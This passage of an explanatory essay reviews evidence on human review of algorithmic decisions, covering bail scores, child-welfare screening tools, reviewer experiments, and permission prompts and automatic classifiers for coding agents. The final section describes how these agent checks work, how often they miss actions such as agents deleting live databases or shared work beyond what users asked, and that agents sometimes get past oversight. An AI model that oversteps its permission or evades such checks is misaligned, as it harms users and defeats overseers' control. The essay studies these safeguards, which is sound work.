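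What happened in Kentucky is much harder to defend. A 2011 law there made release without money bail the default for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, and required judges to give a reason for departing from it. Alex Albright found in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019) that the gap between Black and white defendants grew after the change. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova summarise two causes in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Judges in whiter counties followed the scores more often, so white defendants benefited more from the lenient default. Judges also overrode low and moderate scores more often for Black defendants than for white ones.

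A court that records only its total number of overrides would miss both patterns. Researchers found the Kentucky pattern because they could compare decisions for people with the same score. Requiring judges to give a reason for each override did not prevent the gap, perhaps because they can nearly always find an acceptable one.

### Allegheny County's default for high scores

Child-protection agencies face a similar choice when someone reports a child in danger. Staff must decide within minutes or hours whether to send an investigator. If they wrongly decide not to, a child may stay with someone who is hurting them. A needless investigation also does harm, because it is intrusive and can frighten the child and the parents.

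In August 2016 Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, introduced the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Call workers could already look up hundreds of pieces of information about a family, including earlier reports, criminal records and use of public services, but had little time to. The tool reduces those records to a score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another whether someone will report the child again. The worker sees the highest score that either model gives any child in the report.

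In 2016, the tool marked a report a "mandatory screen-in" if any child in it scored 18 or more on the removal model. Despite the name, investigation was only the default, and a worker could decline to investigate with a supervisor's approval. Each score covers about a twentieth of the children in the data behind the tool, so roughly 15% of children would reach the threshold. A larger share of reports would reach it, because one such child is enough.

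Unlike Canada's approve-only visa program, which reduced scrutiny, Allegheny's default increased it. The county was evidently more worried about missing a child in danger than about making a needless visit.

### When the scores were wrong

After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been calculating some scores incorrectly. Some database queries returned zero for facts that were in the records, so the tool could miss parts of a family's history. Most of the displayed scores were still correct or nearly correct, but in other cases the error moved a report above or below the threshold for a mandatory screen-in.

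De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to see whether workers could tell when the tool was wrong. They recalculated the scores workers should have seen and compared them with the scores on the screen. Workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was wrong, even if overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

The workers could have produced this result without noticing the fault. Someone who never looked at the score, and decided from the call and the records, would also agree more often with correct scores than with wrong ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues therefore first checked whether decisions had changed after the county introduced the tool, and found that they had. The two findings suggest that workers used the score as one piece of evidence and gave it less weight when other evidence conflicted with it.

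We can't tell from the study whether those decisions protected more children. A "correct" score here is only the one the tool would have displayed without the fault, and that score can still be a poor guide to a particular child. The errors were also mostly small. If the tool had been badly wrong about every family, screeners might have noticed the fault more easily, or they might all have been misled.

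### Racial gaps with and without staff discretion

The Allegheny records also show that workers' discretion narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, compared four years of workers' decisions with those the tool would have made alone. Under the tool alone, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With workers deciding, the gap was 9 points. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), a paper on how agencies use such tools, attributes the reduction to workers overriding erroneous decisions. The main result held when the researchers repeated their analysis with updated county data in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

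De-Arteaga and colleagues, by contrast, found that introducing the tool did not clearly widen or narrow racial gaps. The two results are compatible because the studies used different baselines. Cheng and colleagues compared workers' decisions with those the tool would make alone, while De-Arteaga and colleagues compared decisions before and after the launch. Workers may have kept the tool from widening the gap without making it smaller than before.

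A smaller gap also doesn't prove that decisions improved. It could mean that workers spared Black families needless investigations, that they left some Black children in danger, or both. Later removals from home can't show which happened, because a child whom nobody investigates is less likely to be removed, however bad the home is. Researchers need a measure of harm that doesn't come from the agency's own decisions.

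### A randomised trial in Colorado

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, found such a measure in hospital records. They ran a randomised trial covering 4,681 children in a large, unnamed Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to discuss new reports and had to decide unanimously whether to investigate. The teams could see a score from 1 to 20 for about half of the families, chosen at random. A family stayed in the same group if someone reported it again.

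The group that had built Allegheny's tool also built this one. It predicted whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The probability of removal was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15 and 48% for a score of 20. The tool relied mainly on the family's past contact with child protection and did not use the new allegation. Nobody had to consult it, but the teams recorded the score in their notes in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

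Grimon and Mills combined six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate abuse or neglect into an index of harm. Each p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the tool had no effect.

| Outcome | Without the tool | Change with the tool | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index of harm | 0 (by definition) | 0.05 standard deviations lower | 0.046 |
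| Injury-related admissions per child | 0.166 | 21% lower | 0.068 |
| Urgent admissions per child | 0.543 | 13% lower | 0.112 |
| Children in the worst 1% for harm | 1.5% | 60% lower | 0.004 |

These results are encouraging but not conclusive. The result for the index is only just significant at the 0.05 level, and the result for injuries is not. The large effect on the worst-off children is the most striking, but Grimon and Mills had not planned that comparison in advance. The trial detected no change in the number of later reports or removals, but it was too small to rule out a change in removals.

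Teams that could see the scores chose better which reports to investigate, though surprisingly they did not investigate more families overall or more children with high scores. The children they decided not to investigate suffered less harm afterwards than those whom teams without the tool had passed over. Investigators found an injury in about 11% of the cases these teams sent them to, compared with 6% without the tool.

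The teams' notes point to a possible explanation. When teams had the tool, they more often mentioned siblings and custody and used words about time, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills suggest that a summary of the family's history freed workers to think about what had changed. The benefit was concentrated in complicated reports, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes. But the researchers can't rule out that any reminder to consider the family's history would have helped. A county could test this cheaply by showing some teams a one-line prompt instead of a score.

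The trial also found signs that the tool narrowed the racial gap in investigations. Without the tool, teams investigated Black children with below-average scores about 60 percentage points more often than other children with similar scores. With it, the rates were similar. But only 170 children in the sample were Black, and some of the groups compared had as few as 23. The tool also seemed to reduce differences in harm between richer and poorer children and between ethnic groups, but these reductions could be due to chance. An earlier draft reported strong statistical support for them, but that result came from an error in the test.

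### Why these officials did not simply comply

Many of these officials had information that the program lacked. A call worker has heard what the teacher or neighbour said that morning, while the tool uses only the family's history. Colorado's workers trained on examples in which this extra information decided whether to investigate. State law requires them to investigate a clear allegation of sexual abuse even if the child has no history and a score of 1. They should not investigate a complaint that falls outside the legal definition of abuse or neglect, even if the child has a score of 20.

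At the end of the trial, supervisors also correctly described the score as a summary of the family's history rather than a complete measure of future danger. A worker who understands this can accept that a score of 20 is accurate and still decide against a visit, perhaps because an investigator saw the family last month. De-Arteaga and colleagues also distinguish trusting a tool from following it. An agency that treats every override as a sign of distrust will misunderstand why some workers override the score.

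These officials also had real authority to override the tools. Colorado's workers faced no professional consequences for ignoring the tool, and Dane County's judge could legally choose either kind of release. Even in Allegheny, where departing from the highest scores required a second signature, supervisors did approve departures. NaviHealth's care coordinators, who reportedly risked dismissal for straying from the program's estimates, had much less freedom to act on what they knew.

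Accountability may matter too, since laboratory studies have found less automation bias when people must justify their decisions. In Colorado, each worker had to persuade several colleagues, which makes it harder to approve a score without thinking, although a group can also talk itself into deferring to the score.

Officials who have information and authority can still be wrong to override a score. Kentucky's judges had both, and their use of discretion widened a racial gap.

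### Whether the overrides improved decisions

To find out whether overrides help, we have to compare the decisions of officials who see a score with those the score would produce alone. Comparing them with the decisions of officials who see no score shows whether the score is worth providing. In Dane County, the judge who saw the PSA appears to have done better than the PSA would have done alone, at least if we count needless cash bail as a serious harm. But the judge did about as well without the PSA, so the overrides seem to have been useful mainly because they cancelled out advice the judge did not need.

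Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for cases where the PSA might be worth following. Their best rule told the judge to follow it only when the scores for missing court and for a new arrest were relatively high and the violence flag was present. The guaranteed improvement over the judge alone was about four fewer errors per 1,000 cases. A court could reasonably decide that this gain is too small to justify running the tool.

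In Colorado the score was worth providing, if the hospital results hold up, and the workers' judgment seems to have added to its value. The law ruled out a trial in which the tool decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if the county had investigated only the 30% of children with the highest scores. Their assumptions favoured the tool. For example, they assumed that children whom workers investigated, but who would not have been selected by score alone, would have been no worse off without a visit. Even so, under realistic assumptions about how much an investigation helps, the tool alone did no better than workers who had the score. The workers' results were slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance. Relying on the tool alone would also have meant investigating more Hispanic and low-income children than workers did, with no sign of a greater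 reduction in harm.

Grimon and Mills also tested the case for a default like Allegheny's. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams without the tool decided not to investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average. Requiring an investigation might well have protected some of them. When teams could see the score, later harm among the children with a score of 20 they decided not to investigate was only 0.1 standard deviations above average. The groups are small and the difference is uncertain, but it suggests that requiring an investigation adds little once workers can see the score and are free to disagree with it. The requirement would also send investigators to many families whom workers had good reason to leave alone.

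## Experiments on whether reviewers catch a machine's errors

In an experiment, researchers can plant errors in a program's output and count how many of those errors participants correct, whereas in a court or a child-protection agency they seldom know which outputs were wrong. But participants usually have less at stake than a judge does, and often have no information that the program lacks.

### Teachers and an unfair mark

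Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work already marked 5 out of 10, with a list of which of its five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers told a random selection of the teachers that the mark came from a colleague, and told the rest that it came from an AI system. The teachers then gave their own marks, and the table shows how far these were from the fair mark on average.

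| The mark of 5 was | Fair mark | Distance from the fair mark, "colleague" label | Distance from the fair mark, "AI" label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 8 | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Too lenient | 2 | 1.93 | 1.81 |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought an AI had given it. The raw difference was 0.2 points, or 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subjects, regions and other characteristics, it was 0.3 points, or 22%. When the mark was too lenient, believing that an AI had given it made no clear difference.

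Teachers also left much of the error in place, whoever they thought had made it. Keeping the suggested 5 left a mark three points off. On average, teachers removed about half of a harsh error and well under half of a lenient one, although they could see which answers were right. Every teacher saw the 5 before marking, and some may mark generously anyway, so the experiment can't show how much of the remaining error came from the suggestion.

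A harsh mark is like a wrong refusal because both harm the person being assessed. If caseworkers behave like these teachers, they will correct a wrong refusal less readily when it comes from a program, but there will be no similar effect for wrong approvals. That supports Canada's rule that a program may approve a visitor but not refuse one.

In Monash University's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou attributes the effect to people taking strictness in an AI as a sign of competence. This explanation is plausible but tentative, because the researchers asked teachers for their opinion of the grader only after they had marked the work, and on average teachers rated the AI as less able than the colleague even when it was harsh. The effect also appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between these groups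 are uncertain, but the results give schools no reason to assume that their keenest users of AI will be the best at checking it.

Each teacher marked one exercise, and no real student's grade depended on it. The task was also unusually easy. When marking an essay without a list of correct answers, teachers might defer to the program more because they are unsure, or they might rely more on their own reading.

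### Errors that are hard to see

Reviewers catch some kinds of error far more often than others. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) asked 2,784 online workers to check figures that an AI had supposedly copied from companies' reports on greenhouse gas emissions. The researchers had written these figures themselves. Everyone saw the same ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure.

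Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits. They caught about 77% when the wrong figure was in the table but belonged to another year or category. When they had to apply the rules on which emissions count, they caught only 31%. In the housing-benefit example, a reviewer who caught 82% of errors would be worth paying for on claims with up to an 88% chance of being valid. If the reviewer caught only 31%, that limit would fall to about 68%. An office that tests its caseworkers with typing mistakes will therefore overestimate how well they catch a misapplied rule.

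Beck and colleagues also tested whether extra work discourages corrections. Half of the participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while the other half also had to type the right one. Those with the extra step missed more errors but flagged fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for other factors. But if missing an error is much more harmful than querying a correct output, the extra step does more harm than good. Allegheny County's rule that a supervisor must approve some overrides adds work in the same way.

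Attitudes to AI mattered more than age, sex or ethnicity. Among the roughly 44% of participants who had answered a survey on AI and automation a week earlier, those who viewed AI favourably missed more errors. Sceptics were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitudes cannot be assigned at random, so sceptics may differ in other ways.

Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference. The bonus was only £0.75 and most people could not expect to win it, so the result is weak evidence about how much money could help. A bonus also can't help people who don't understand the rule they are applying.

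In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) found that very large errors were harder to notice. Their 292 participants, students at the Swiss university ETH Zurich, used short profiles to predict how well other people had done in a maths test. They could take advice from a statistical model or from another person. The researchers chose human estimates that almost matched the model's, so the advice differed only in its source.

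According to *Putting a Human in the Loop*, the researchers' own summary on Oxford Law Blogs, participants adjusted the advice less often and by smaller amounts when its error was larger. This held for both sources of advice. Overall, their adjustments made the predictions less accurate.

The students had only the profile, which contained nothing to show that a particular prediction was badly wrong. If the model put someone at the 70th percentile because she had good grades, but she was ill on the day and finished at the 20th, her profile would not show the illness. The result is therefore much less relevant to a caseworker who can telephone the applicant.

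### Biased advice about applicants

Bias is even harder to catch, because each recommendation can look reasonable on its own. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) tested this in *No Thoughts Just AI* with 528 people who chose applicants for 16 occupations. Each participant worked through up to four scenarios, picking three of five men to interview in each. According to the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), two candidates were white, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. The researchers had matched the other four for quality.

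Participants chose white and non-white candidates about equally when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. When the simulated AI favoured one group, participants favoured that group too, up to 90% of the time. They did so whether the bias matched common racial stereotypes or reversed them. Some participants followed biased recommendations that they had rated as poor or unimportant.

The candidates were equally good, which limits what this shows. Participants who followed the AI did not have to choose a worse candidate, and may have used its recommendation to break a tie. They might have resisted more if it had favoured clearly weaker applicants. But employers do face near-ties, and a small push in each one can exclude a whole group. A manager who sees one shortlist can't detect this, but the employer can by comparing hundreds of decisions.

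In another experiment, professionals resisted a program's advice much more but did not remove its bias. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports an experiment with 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. All five researchers are affiliated with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Participants chose between two applicants for a job or a loan 12 times, and their pay depended on how well one of the people they chose had performed. Job applicants had to add numbers, and loan applicants had to decide whether to repay money voluntarily.

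The researchers gave a third of the participants no AI. Another third saw grades from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw grades from a "generic" program that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told participants which kind of program they had and warned that relying on the generic one could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the two programs equally. Even when a program strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time. The generic program still changed the outcome. People working alone somewhat favoured women, while those using the generic program favoured men and also treated Italians worse. The fair program removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality.

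Most participants would have earned more by following either program every time, so their overrides were often mistakes by the standard of the experiment. In interviews, professionals said they needed clearer guidance on when to override and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. They also said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. A company that relies on its staff to correct a discriminatory program therefore has to tell them it wants this.

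### When a person and a program do better together

These experiments mostly test whether people resist bad advice, but whether a reviewer is worth having also depends on how often the advice is good. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, a program alone and the two together. It expresses each difference as Hedges' g, which is the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of results. A value around 0.2 is usually considered small, and around 0.5 medium.

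| Performance of the person with the program, compared with | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 |
| The better of the two alone, all tasks | −0.23 |
| The better of the two alone, decision tasks | −0.27 |
| The better of the two alone, creation tasks | +0.19 |
| The better of the two alone, where the person was better | +0.46 |
| The better of the two alone, where the program was better | −0.54 |

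People did better with a program than without one, but on average the pair did worse than the better of the two alone. This loss appeared in decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options. In tasks such as writing text or making images, the pair did better than either alone, but there were few such tasks, and the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Even so, the results for the two kinds of task clearly differed.

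Two tasks from one of the experiments illustrate the effect of relative skill. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the program was right 73% of the time and people 55%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was 14 points better than people alone but four points worse than the program alone. In classifying pictures of birds, the program was again right 73% of the time, but people were right 81% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

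This gives a benefit office another reason to measure its caseworkers' own accuracy. The averages combine very different results from individual experiments, and the experimental tasks may not resemble office work. In more than 95% of the setups, a person made the final decision after seeing the program's output. The results are therefore weak evidence about dividing cases between people and programs, which only three experiments tried in any form.

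The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, so most of the programs they tested were weaker than current ones. Today's language models outperform people on many more tasks. If the pattern holds, adding a reviewer will lower accuracy more often than it did in those experiments, unless the reviewer knows something that the model doesn't.

Language models also make errors that careful reading cannot reveal. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Ineliminable Anchor*, report that about one in 277 biomedical papers in early 2026 cited a work that does not exist. An invented reference can have a plausible title, authors and year, so a reviewer has to look it up to catch it. Li and colleagues prove more generally that if a correct case and a faulty one leave identical records, an automatic monitor that reads only the record cannot judge both correctly, and adding monitors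 that read the same record does not help. A second caseworker who reads only the same summary as the first has the same limit.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

**Having reviewers judge a case before they see the program's output** is one of the better-supported safeguards. Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians and laypeople deferred more to a language model when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Physicians deferred especially strongly if they first saw the model's explanation. Earlier experiments also found that people made better use of a program after committing to a preliminary decision. This method takes longer because the reviewer has to do the whole job without help, so it suits a small number of risky cases better than a queue of thousands. An office would also have to record the first decision, or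 a hurried reviewer could skip it.

Explanations, a commonly proposed safeguard, can make a program's errors harder to catch. In *AI Transparency Paradox*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues had 257 medical students make 3,855 diagnoses with AI advice. Explanations raised the students' accuracy by 4.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.6 points when it was wrong. If the advice were right 90% of the time, explanations would raise overall accuracy by about 3.4 points, but more of the program's errors would still get past the students. The person affected by a decision may also need an explanation to contest it.

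In the 106 experiments, explanations made no significant difference on average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same 74 papers in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* and found a possible reason. Only 10 of the papers included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Explanations were associated with better results than the person or the program achieved alone when participants got this feedback (g = +0.30, though the true value could be zero), and with worse results when they did not (g = −0.31). People may need feedback to learn to recognise when a convincing explanation accompanies a wrong answer.

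None of the papers varied feedback at random, so something else may account for the difference. Feedback also doesn't always work. Digital Health Insights describes experiments by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which an AI wrongly classified fictitious patients by how well they would respond to a treatment. The physicians who treated them kept believing the classification despite contrary results, even when the treatment did nothing. Many offices, including visa offices, have little feedback to give.

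Displaying the program's confidence made no significant difference on average in the 106 experiments. A well-calibrated confidence score is probably more useful for choosing which cases to review than for persuading the reviewer.

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) report three experiments with a medical setting and conclude that warnings reduce the influence of biased advice. In the hiring experiment, people who first took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status were 13% more likely to select candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job. Both measures are inexpensive and worth trying, but a reviewer must still work out which outputs are wrong. Megalokonomou argues that people also need practice with the specific ways their judgement fails.

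**Planted errors.** A manager can measure how many errors staff catch by mixing known errors into the queue, as airports do when they project images of weapons onto luggage scans. It is uncertain whether this also helps staff catch more. In the emissions experiment, some participants met three errors in the first three tables and others met none, and both groups did about equally well on the rest. But nobody told participants that they had seen errors. Showing staff what they missed might work better.

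Doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a refusal, as Cigna's did, obviously need more time, but it is less clear how much extra time helps above some minimum. Participants who spent longer on the emissions task missed fewer errors, after adjustment for other factors, but they also rejected more correct figures. They chose their own pace, so those who took longer may have been more careful to begin with. An employer could test the effect of smaller caseloads by giving randomly chosen staff half as many cases and planting the same errors in both groups' queues.

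### Green's objection to oversight rules

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2021) uses such evidence to argue against the rules themselves. Ben Green, then at the University of Michigan, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Some restricted decisions made without human involvement, some told officials to keep their discretion, and others required "meaningful" oversight. Green concludes that people can't reliably do what any of these rules require, because reviewers follow bad advice, override good advice, and improve little with training or explanations.

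The more original part of Green's argument is that an agency that wants a doubtful program can reassure critics by pointing to the official who will check it. If the program then harms someone, the agency can blame the official, who chose neither the program nor the workload. Green's example is Austria's employment service, which called its program for sorting jobseekers objective and precise. When people criticised the program, the service described it as only a "second opinion" that staff would review.

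In Sele and Chugunova's experiment, participants chose an algorithm's advice over a person's 66% of the time when they could not change it, and 7 percentage points more often when they could. Being able to adjust the advice also made them more confident in their predictions, although their adjustments made the predictions worse. The participants were students, not agency staff, but the experiment suggests that a right to intervene can make a program more acceptable without making it safer.

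Under Green's proposal, an agency would have to justify a program in writing before using it, show that any planned oversight works, and obtain public approval. It would also have to improve or stop using a program that officials would not trust without many overrides.

The best reply is that some reviewers are better placed than others to catch errors. In many experiments, people have to outperform the program with the same information it has, or less. Allegheny's call workers had also heard what the caller said, and they gave less weight to scores that had been calculated wrongly. The meta-analysis found that where people alone were better than the program, people and program together did better than either alone. Some errors also have no technical remedy, because the relevant fact arrived after the program ran, for example in a letter.

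Oversight can have purposes other than catching errors. Corrêa and colleagues (2025) identify accountability as one purpose of oversight under the EU's AI Act, because the rules assign it to particular people. A tenant facing eviction has good reason to want a named official who must hear her and answer for the decision. But this works only if the official can change the result, and if the official can't, Green is right that the agency has found someone to blame.

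The reply weakens Green's claim that people generally can't oversee programs, but the main demand still holds. Because some reviewers help and others do harm, an agency that relies on a reviewer to make a program safe should have to show that its own reviewers catch errors. Even that would not be enough for a program whose purpose is unjust, since accurate checking only makes such a program work better.

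### Why a high agreement rate does not prove rubber-stamping

Regulators have looked for a simpler test, such as how often people agree with a program. Green notes that official guidance in Europe and the UK has warned that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree too often. But frequent agreement doesn't by itself show that reviewers are failing to check the output, because a good reviewer of a good program should agree with it nearly all the time.

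Suppose a program makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 980 right. The table compares four reviewers.

| Reviewer | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Agreement with the program | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 0 | 100% | 98% |
| Catches half of the errors | 10 | 0 | 99% | 99% |
| Catches every error | 20 | 0 | 98% | 100% |
| Overturns 20 outputs at random | 0 or 1 | 19 or 20 | 98% | About 96% |

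The perfect reviewer and the random one have the same agreement rate. Small samples are even less informative. A perfect reviewer who handles 50 of these cases in a week has a 36% chance of seeing no errors, and would then correctly approve every output.

Requiring more disagreement could do harm. If a manager demanded the 10% disagreement rate that Wisconsin's corrections department expected, this program's reviewers would have to overturn 100 outputs, at least 80 of them correct. Low agreement doesn't prove careful review either. The Italian and German professionals chose the applicant whom the program strongly preferred only about 55% of the time, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

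Reviewers' rate of agreement with a program becomes useful once someone has measured the program's error rate independently. Dividing the override rate by the error rate gives the highest share of errors the reviewers could have caught. If a program is wrong in 30% of cases and reviewers override only 2%, they catch at most one error in 15. If the program is wrong in 2% of cases, the same override rate gives an uninformative limit of 100%.

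An office therefore has to measure both how many wrong outputs its reviewers correct and how many correct outputs they make wrong. It can do this by planting test cases among the ordinary ones, using invented applicants or closed files so that nobody is harmed if a reviewer misses an error. The planted errors should resemble the program's real ones, including misapplied rules, and reviewers should not be able to tell the planted cases from ordinary ones.

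Testing a reviewer with planted errors doesn't take many cases. If the reviewer misses 29 in a row, the office can be 95% confident that he or she catches fewer than one in ten errors of that kind. A program that is right 98% of the time would take about 1,450 cases to make 29 errors on its own, and someone would still have to identify them.

Planted errors show whether a reviewer notices mistakes, but not how much the output influences the decision. To measure that, the office can give similar reviewers the same closed files with the output hidden, shown or reversed. If their decisions change whenever the output does, they are following it, however long they spend on each file. Time records can rule out careful review, as they did at Cigna, but can't confirm it. Participants in the emissions experiment spent an average of 55 seconds both on the tables they judged correctly and on those they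 got wrong.

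## Permission prompts for AI agents: allow, ask or deny

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an AI agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages. Programmers were the first to use agents on a large scale, through products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A programmer describes a task, and the agent may take hundreds of steps to complete it, reading files, changing them and running commands.

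Claude Code's settings assign each step the agent proposes to one of three tiers: allow (sufficient), ask (advisory) or deny (excluded). Claude Code runs an allowed step at once, shows the user a permission prompt before a step marked "ask", and blocks a denied one. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, so a narrow permission can't override a broad ban. The software around the model enforces the rules, so enforcement doesn't depend on the model following instructions.

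### One task, four actions

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks an agent to fix the order form. The agent reads the form's code, edits it and installs a package (ready-made code from the internet). It then decides that an old-looking database is in the way and tries to delete it, but the database holds the shop's live orders. The table shows how these actions are handled under the settings described in Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* and OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*.

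| Proposed action | Claude Code, Manual mode | Claude Code, auto mode | Codex, usual settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the file | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Edit the file | Asks | Runs | Runs |
| Install a package | Asks | Runs after a check, if the project already lists the package | Asks, because the download needs network access |
| Delete the live database | Asks | Blocks, unless the programmer named that database | Asks, if the command needs network access |

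In auto mode, a second model called the classifier reviews risky actions instead of the user. Anthropic introduced this mode as an option in March 2026, and current versions of Claude Code normally start in it.

Codex relies more on a sandbox, a restricted area enforced by the computer's operating system. The agent can work freely inside the project folder but has to ask before acting outside it. This protects the live database if it is on another machine. But if the shop kept its orders in an ordinary file inside the project folder, Codex could apparently delete them without asking.

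### What users do with the prompts

Users approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic put the approval rate at 93% in *How we built Claude Code auto mode* and at 97% in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). As with other reviewers, a high approval rate proves little on its own. The rejection rate for plans is more informative: users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code shows them before it starts work. They may reject some because they prefer another design, but they evidently read plans more closely than commands.

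Anthropic also measured how often people catch dangerous commands. A research firm gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This decline is approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying attention to what they approve.

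The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so programmers guarding their own live database would probably do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that its automatic check beats people. Even so, 13.6% is a very low rate for commands chosen to be obviously dangerous.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission prompts switched off. Other users choose "don't ask again", which quietly widens what the agent may do, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out. At OpenAI, a sizeable minority of users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent do almost anything a program can do.

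*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let actions run without prompts, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. Prompts usually show a command rather than its effect on the user's files, so a programmer who approves a request to run "setup.py" approves whatever that script contains.

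### From approving steps to interrupting

Anthropic's study of autonomy found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals about 20% of the time, and that this share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops.

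Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when needed. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the user has moved from approval to something like a veto, so the agent's output is now enough for an action to go ahead unless the user stops it.

Interruptions are only partly a safety check. In 32% of cases users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more steering. Some actions, such as a deletion that takes half a second, finish before anyone can interrupt them.

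The agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. Claude Code did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. This helps when the agent detects its own uncertainty, but it wouldn't help the shop, whose agent was confident that the database was old.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action. The tester results support this for routine commands, where constant prompts seem to make people less attentive when a dangerous command appears. The results give little reason to remove approval for rare, high-stakes actions, and Anthropic still advises people to personally review major changes to live systems.

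### The error rates of automatic checks

Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the tester study, or 89%, including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers caught only six that auto mode missed. If they had also reviewed every command it let through, and behaved the same way, the share caught would have risen to 89.6%. They might have paid more attention with far fewer prompts, though.

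The classifier did less well on real mistakes. Anthropic collected 52 cases where an agent went beyond what its user wanted, for example by deleting shared work after a vague request to tidy up. The classifier missed 17% of them, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be about 10% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

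The classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff. Wrong blocks can still outnumber correct ones because dangerous actions are rare. If ten in 10,000 actions were dangerous, it would block about eight of those and 40 harmless ones.

A program can reasonably block an agent's action without a person's involvement because a wrong block usually leads to one retry, in which the agent receives a reason and looks for another way to do the job. By contrast, a benefit office could not accept five wrong refusals for every correct one, and Canada does not let a program refuse a visitor without a person's involvement. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

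OpenAI has a similar check for Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from inside the company. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. Asking about every action outside the sandbox would have meant 720 interruptions, but the automatic reviewer approved 713 of these actions and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

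The reviewer caught 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent went too far. The sandbox accounts for most of the reduction in prompts, since it makes it safe to leave thousands of actions unreviewed. Neither company treats its check as a guarantee, and agents sometimes get past oversight.

### Why actions are harder to judge one at a time

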